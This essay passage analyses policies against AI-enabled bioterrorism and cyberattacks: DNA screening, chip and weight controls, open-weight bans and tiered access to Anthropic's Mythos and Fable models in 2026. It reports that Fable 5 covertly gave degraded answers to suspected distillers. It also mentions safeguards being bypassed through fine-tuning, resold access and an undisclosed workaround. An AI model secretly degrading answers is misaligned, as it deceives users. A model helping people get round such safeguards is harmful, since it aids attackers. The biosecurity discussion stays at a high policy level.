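For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. One of the 24 AI risks the experts rated covered cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. On average, they gave it a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and 12 percent if they took practical, affordable precautions. More than a quarter of the experts put it among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk.

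This estimate is not specific to bioterrorism, let alone to a lone actor, because the category also includes computer attacks and autonomous weapons, both of which armies can use. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough computer attack might cause such losses without killing anybody. The respondents also gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so they may have tended to give high estimates in general.

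By comparison, the forecasters' first estimate for a major outbreak, 0.3 percent a year, comes to about 1.5 percent over five years. Some of the gap must come from the two groups answering different questions. But the outbreak estimate is the better starting point for anyone worried about engineered germs, because it is about the narrower danger and comes partly from people with a record of accurate forecasts.

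### RAND's plan and the DNA order

In August 2026 RAND published a plan called *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who had worked on biodefence policy in the White House, led the study, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. AInauten's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that the plan has nine strategies, aimed at a range of possible attackers, and treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

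RAND reasons that no single safeguard can be relied on. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, lists the layers of defense as restricting access, screening the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Using several layers suits a danger whose most likely source is disputed. A chatbot filter may stop a novice but barely slow an expert, while a quick response to an outbreak helps no matter who caused it. Layers help less if a single mistake or clever trick defeats several of them at once.

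Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world, and a person who wants to build a virus from its sequence would probably need to buy some. The companies can screen orders by comparing them with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, the sequence that Joy and Kurzweil had wanted to remove from public databases.

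The American government has addressed the problem mainly by attaching conditions to research funding. In 2024 the White House drew up rules requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, and in 2025 a new administration ordered a revision. Such rules don't cover a lone actor working without federal funding. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was still no federal requirement for suppliers to screen orders. He supports one as a supplement to the safeguards on AI systems.

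Lists also go out of date. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that a fixed list would be inadequate if people could easily design new organisms, although it considered that ability well beyond the AI systems of the time. In 2025 a team at Microsoft used design software to produce 76,000 altered versions of dangerous sequences, to show that screening could miss them. The team never made any of them to test whether they would work, after hearing that somebody might mistake this for an attempt to develop a biological weapon.

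In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is supposed to use AI to find new medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

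## Proposals to control AI models as nuclear material is controlled

RAND's layers of defence assume that a great many people will have capable AI systems. Other proposals would limit who gets such systems, drawing heavily on the way governments have kept uranium and plutonium away from terrorists.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed of these proposals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Much of their paper is about great powers, which they expect to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by threatening sabotage. Threats work less well on people whose behaviour is hard to predict, so they propose limiting what "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups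 and small pariah states, are able to do. They call this nonproliferation, which means keeping a weapon or capability from spreading to more holders.

They favour restriction because they think attackers have the advantage. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the owners of power grids and waterworks often patch their software years late or never. Where a technology favours defenders, they would let it spread freely. Their main example of a rogue actor is Aum Shinrikyo, which they say operated with "limited expertise" and could have done far more harm with AI. This understates the sect's capabilities. It had millions of dollars and several trained scientists, and its biological attacks still failed. But an AI system that supplied the missing laboratory skill might have helped it succeed.

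### One person and a quarter of a million deaths

People who want to restrict access to AI models often argue from a short history of weapons. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that one person could harm perhaps five people with a rock, perhaps 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. They suggest that one person misusing a powerful enough AI system could harm everybody. They cite a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, where the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research threatens human existence, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. A commenter in the online discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalls Tegmark's progression from sticks to guns to bombs and calls it a heuristic, or rule of thumb.

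The claim is usually that one person in 1945 could kill a quarter of a million people. Estimates of the combined deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000, so neither bomb killed that many. Grey and Segerie's word "harm" is easier to defend because it can include the injured and the homeless.

The atomic bomb is a poor example of one person causing a catastrophe. About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, more than twice the highest estimate of the number killed by the two bombs. A crew of twelve, acting on orders, flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. One person could cause such a catastrophe only if they already had a finished bomb and could set it off alone. The American government later added locks to its weapons and imposed the two-person rule to prevent this.

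The claim may fit AI better than it fits the bomb. Training a leading model takes a large company and an enormous number of chips, but one person can then use a copy of it. The chips correspond to the industry that made the bomb, and the trained weights correspond to the bomb.

### Chips as fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips can't be emailed abroad, as algorithms can, and computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests.

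Under their plan, a seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any intended transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would confirm that nobody had moved the chips. A chip could also time signals from several landmarks to work out roughly which country it was in, and shut down if it was not allowed there. It might also need regular permission from a trusted authority to keep running. Chips would be easier to control than uranium in this respect, because uranium cannot have such safeguards built in.

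An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists partly accepts the comparison. Both a nuclear explosion and a large language model need finite physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study defence policy, were more sceptical in AI Frontiers in June 2025. They describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better methods get more out of existing chips. Export controls also encourage buyers to look for substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn think such controls can gain a country some time but can't stop the technology from spreading.

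Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a different objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. As an invented example, suppose a model that can coach a novice through making a virus costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls to a fifth of its previous level every year. After two years it costs $4 million, and after four years $160,000. A government that wants to keep this ability from terrorists therefore has to watch more people every year, while one that only wants to know who is building the world's best model can keep watching a few giant data centres.

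Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. At first, inspectors would watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The system would become more intrusive and less effective, and end up close to the universal surveillance that Bostrom described.

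Running a model that somebody else has released also takes far fewer chips than training one. Toner thinks chip controls are useless against a person with eight chips in a basement, but realistic for limiting how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports chip controls for a similar reason. He wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, chiefly China. The comparison with uranium is therefore fairly good when the concern is a rival government, but poor when it is a lone actor.

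### Weights as a weapon that someone could steal

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that companies guard the weights somewhat as governments guard weapons secrets. Only employees who needed the weights would have access. Governments would let companies vet applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows, and would help them share information about people dismissed as serious security risks. A company might also announce, truthfully or not, that it had planted flaws in its weights to deter thieves.

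These proposals are often meant to guard against an insider, but a different kind from the deranged officer people feared in the 1950s. An employee could be sane and release a model because they believe nobody should restrict access to technology, and psychiatric screening would not catch such a person.

They don't expect to keep out a superpower's spies. Doing so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff. In most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers. They also think a public leak could be much worse than a theft by a rival government, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to use a model to make a biological weapon.

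A model's weights are harder to protect from theft than a warhead. An owner can discover that a warhead is missing by counting the rest, and then search for it, but may not notice the theft of weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The thief can then make unlimited further copies. A stolen warhead still has its coded lock inside, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people who have a model's weights can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further. A company also earns money from its weights only while customers are using them, whereas an army can store a warhead in a bunker for years.

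Security requirements are the least controversial part of the plan, because the burden falls on companies and their staff. Amodei would require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards and to hire people to try to break in. Critics object mainly to relying on these measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if keeping models secret is the main defence, a single leak would defeat it.

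### Open release as publishing a bomb design

Some developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to publishing a "cookbook" for biological weapons, which people could exploit forever. They want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Releasing a model's weights gives away more, in one respect, than publishing a bomb design. Someone with the design still has to build the bomb, while someone who downloads the model can run it right away on rented computers. That may be all an attacker needs for a computer attack, but for a biological attack the model can only provide instruction, and the attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and some skill.

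Suppressing a model also harms the public much more than suppressing the design of a hydrogen bomb. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the bomb design, but researchers, small companies and people defending computer networks all use open-weight models. It is also unclear which models a ban should cover. The models in the Active Site trial scored highly on virology tests but did not clearly help the novices, so a ban based on such scores would cover many models before anyone had shown that they could turn a beginner into a virologist.

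In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan look to the internet for precedents instead. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software, asked for a secret way to read encrypted messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and the same technology now protects online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

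These cases show that officials can exaggerate the danger of information and that a law can punish bad intent instead of publication. They are less useful for judging a technology that might help someone start a pandemic, because no one expected encryption to kill millions.

The argument intensified again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Some people said that computer systems would not be ready for an open-weight equivalent. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that they were basing one sweeping policy on many unknowns, and that the policy might itself weaken cybersecurity. He recalled similar alarm when OpenAI withheld an early language model, GPT-2, in 2019. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls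 the capability at all, or only decides who can use it easily. This is a serious problem for a purely American ban, because the best open-weight models now come from China, but less so for an international agreement if China could be persuaded to join.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes an intermediate approach, with stricter conditions for release as models become more capable. In the most dangerous fields, developers might give weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases admit only certain researchers. But each approved user would then have a copy to protect.

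### An atomic energy agency for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. In 2026 Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, called for an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace*, a two-part study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines that programme's successes and failures because many AI proposals draw on it.

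An AI agency would have trouble deciding what to inspect for. Horowitz and Kahn observe that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even one old bomb transforms its position. AI becomes more useful gradually, so inspectors would have no obvious point at which to raise the alarm. Civilian and military AI are also much harder to separate than civilian and military nuclear programmes. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, warned that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation.

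Horowitz and Kahn prefer existing bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Airlines follow common rules because they want to land in other countries. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI, but a person who wants to spread a disease has no such reason to follow a standard. Horowitz and Kahn say these risks deserve serious attention, though in 2025 they were still unsure whether the risks were real.

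Amodei also bases his proposal on aviation, though he is far more worried. He wants outside experts to test whether the largest models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. The government could then block a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, but he doesn't want to write rules for that yet. His tests would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. If Toner is right about falling costs, developers will later be able to build models with the same dangerous abilities using less computing than that threshold, so the government would have to keep revising it.

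### Denial or resilience

Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all want governments to put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To defend against biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks faster, stockpiling protective equipment and working on a universal flu vaccine.

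Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and repairing software faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far better than any unaided human have been free for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than an outsider can. Concentrating AI in a few companies might make attacks worse, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers shared the same flaws.

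Hendrycks and colleagues' point about slow repairs is a fair reply. A browser updates itself within days, but a water company may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They doubt it can help for long, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

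The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it would give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment. Toner reads the paper as a plan to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but she also supports delaying open releases to allow more time to prepare. They still disagree about what to do when that time runs out. The proposed ban on open-weight models with expert virology skills has no end date, and governments would need harsher measures to enforce it as training costs fell.

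If the delay lasts only a few months, there is time to repair a popular program, but not to replace a waterworks' control system or build vaccine factories. A delay that short makes denial look futile, and it is also a problem for resilience unless governments start preparing before the capability appears. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of preparation, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Toner says that if AI advances fast enough, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

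### Who could use the best models in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time. On 9 June, less than three months after withholding Mythos from the public, Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

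Three days later the American government treated both models much like controlled weapons technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not comply without shutting both models off for everyone. It said the order gave no details of the danger, but it understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that Amazon had alerted the White House.

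David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, says in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly".

The episode shows that export law is poorly suited to this danger. The government used a rule about nationality, which would not have applied to Kaczynski or Ivins, who were both American. Even if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American with the same intentions would have kept his access. The order also affected many people who had done nothing wrong, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's main objections to such emergency measures.

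The shutdown was temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the company was selling Fable 5.1 to the public and offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In November the company replaced them with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

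Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly recommended that companies check who a customer is before giving access to dangerous abilities, and cut off anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. This lets a virologist get help with their work without giving everyone else the same help. But the checks can approve the wrong person. If the FBI is right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, the attacker was someone who would have looked like an ideal applicant.

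Tiered access also depends on what competitors do. CEPS notes that one company's restraint works only if nobody else builds the same thing, and cites 2026 figures showing the best closed model just 3.3 percent ahead of the best open one on a popular ranking. That ranking measures which answers users prefer, so it is weak evidence of dangerous abilities. Still, the best open-weight models were only some months behind at the end of the year.

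Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a cheaper model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give weaker answers to people suspected of distillation, without telling them. Researchers objected that this misled users and hampered open research, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Uranium controls don't have to deal with a similar problem, because buying power from a reactor doesn't help a customer make more uranium.

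### What the cyberattacks show

Computer crime partly tests what happens when many people get capable AI. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

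On 24 November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

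Supporters of restriction can point out that attacks increased when the tools spread. Some people had evidently been holding back because hacking took too much skill or effort, though the report doesn't show how many were beginners rather than experienced criminals doing more. The resold accounts also show that people can get around controls on customers. Supporters of resilience can point out that ordinary precautions still protected people who had taken them.

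Biological attacks will not necessarily rise in the same way. A hacker can work entirely on a computer, easily try again thousands of times, and make money from the attack. Someone who wants to make a virus has to work with living material, may lose days or weeks to each failed attempt, and can seldom profit from it.

The reassuring part of the report doesn't apply to biology either. If one hacker in a thousand succeeds, the harm is usually brief and limited to one company. A contagious germ could spread around the world, and human immune systems can't be updated overnight as software can. Amodei similarly says that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage and the worst outcome is so much worse.

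Attacks might also involve new kinds of weapons. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), Steph Guerra distinguished between AI helping people make known biological weapons, helping them evade controls, and designing weapons that don't exist in nature. Scientists have already used AI models to design new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. A germ new to humans would be especially dangerous because nobody would have immunity to it.

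If would-be bioterrorists behave like this year's hackers, most of them will start with known methods and germs. DNA suppliers could stop many of them by screening orders properly.
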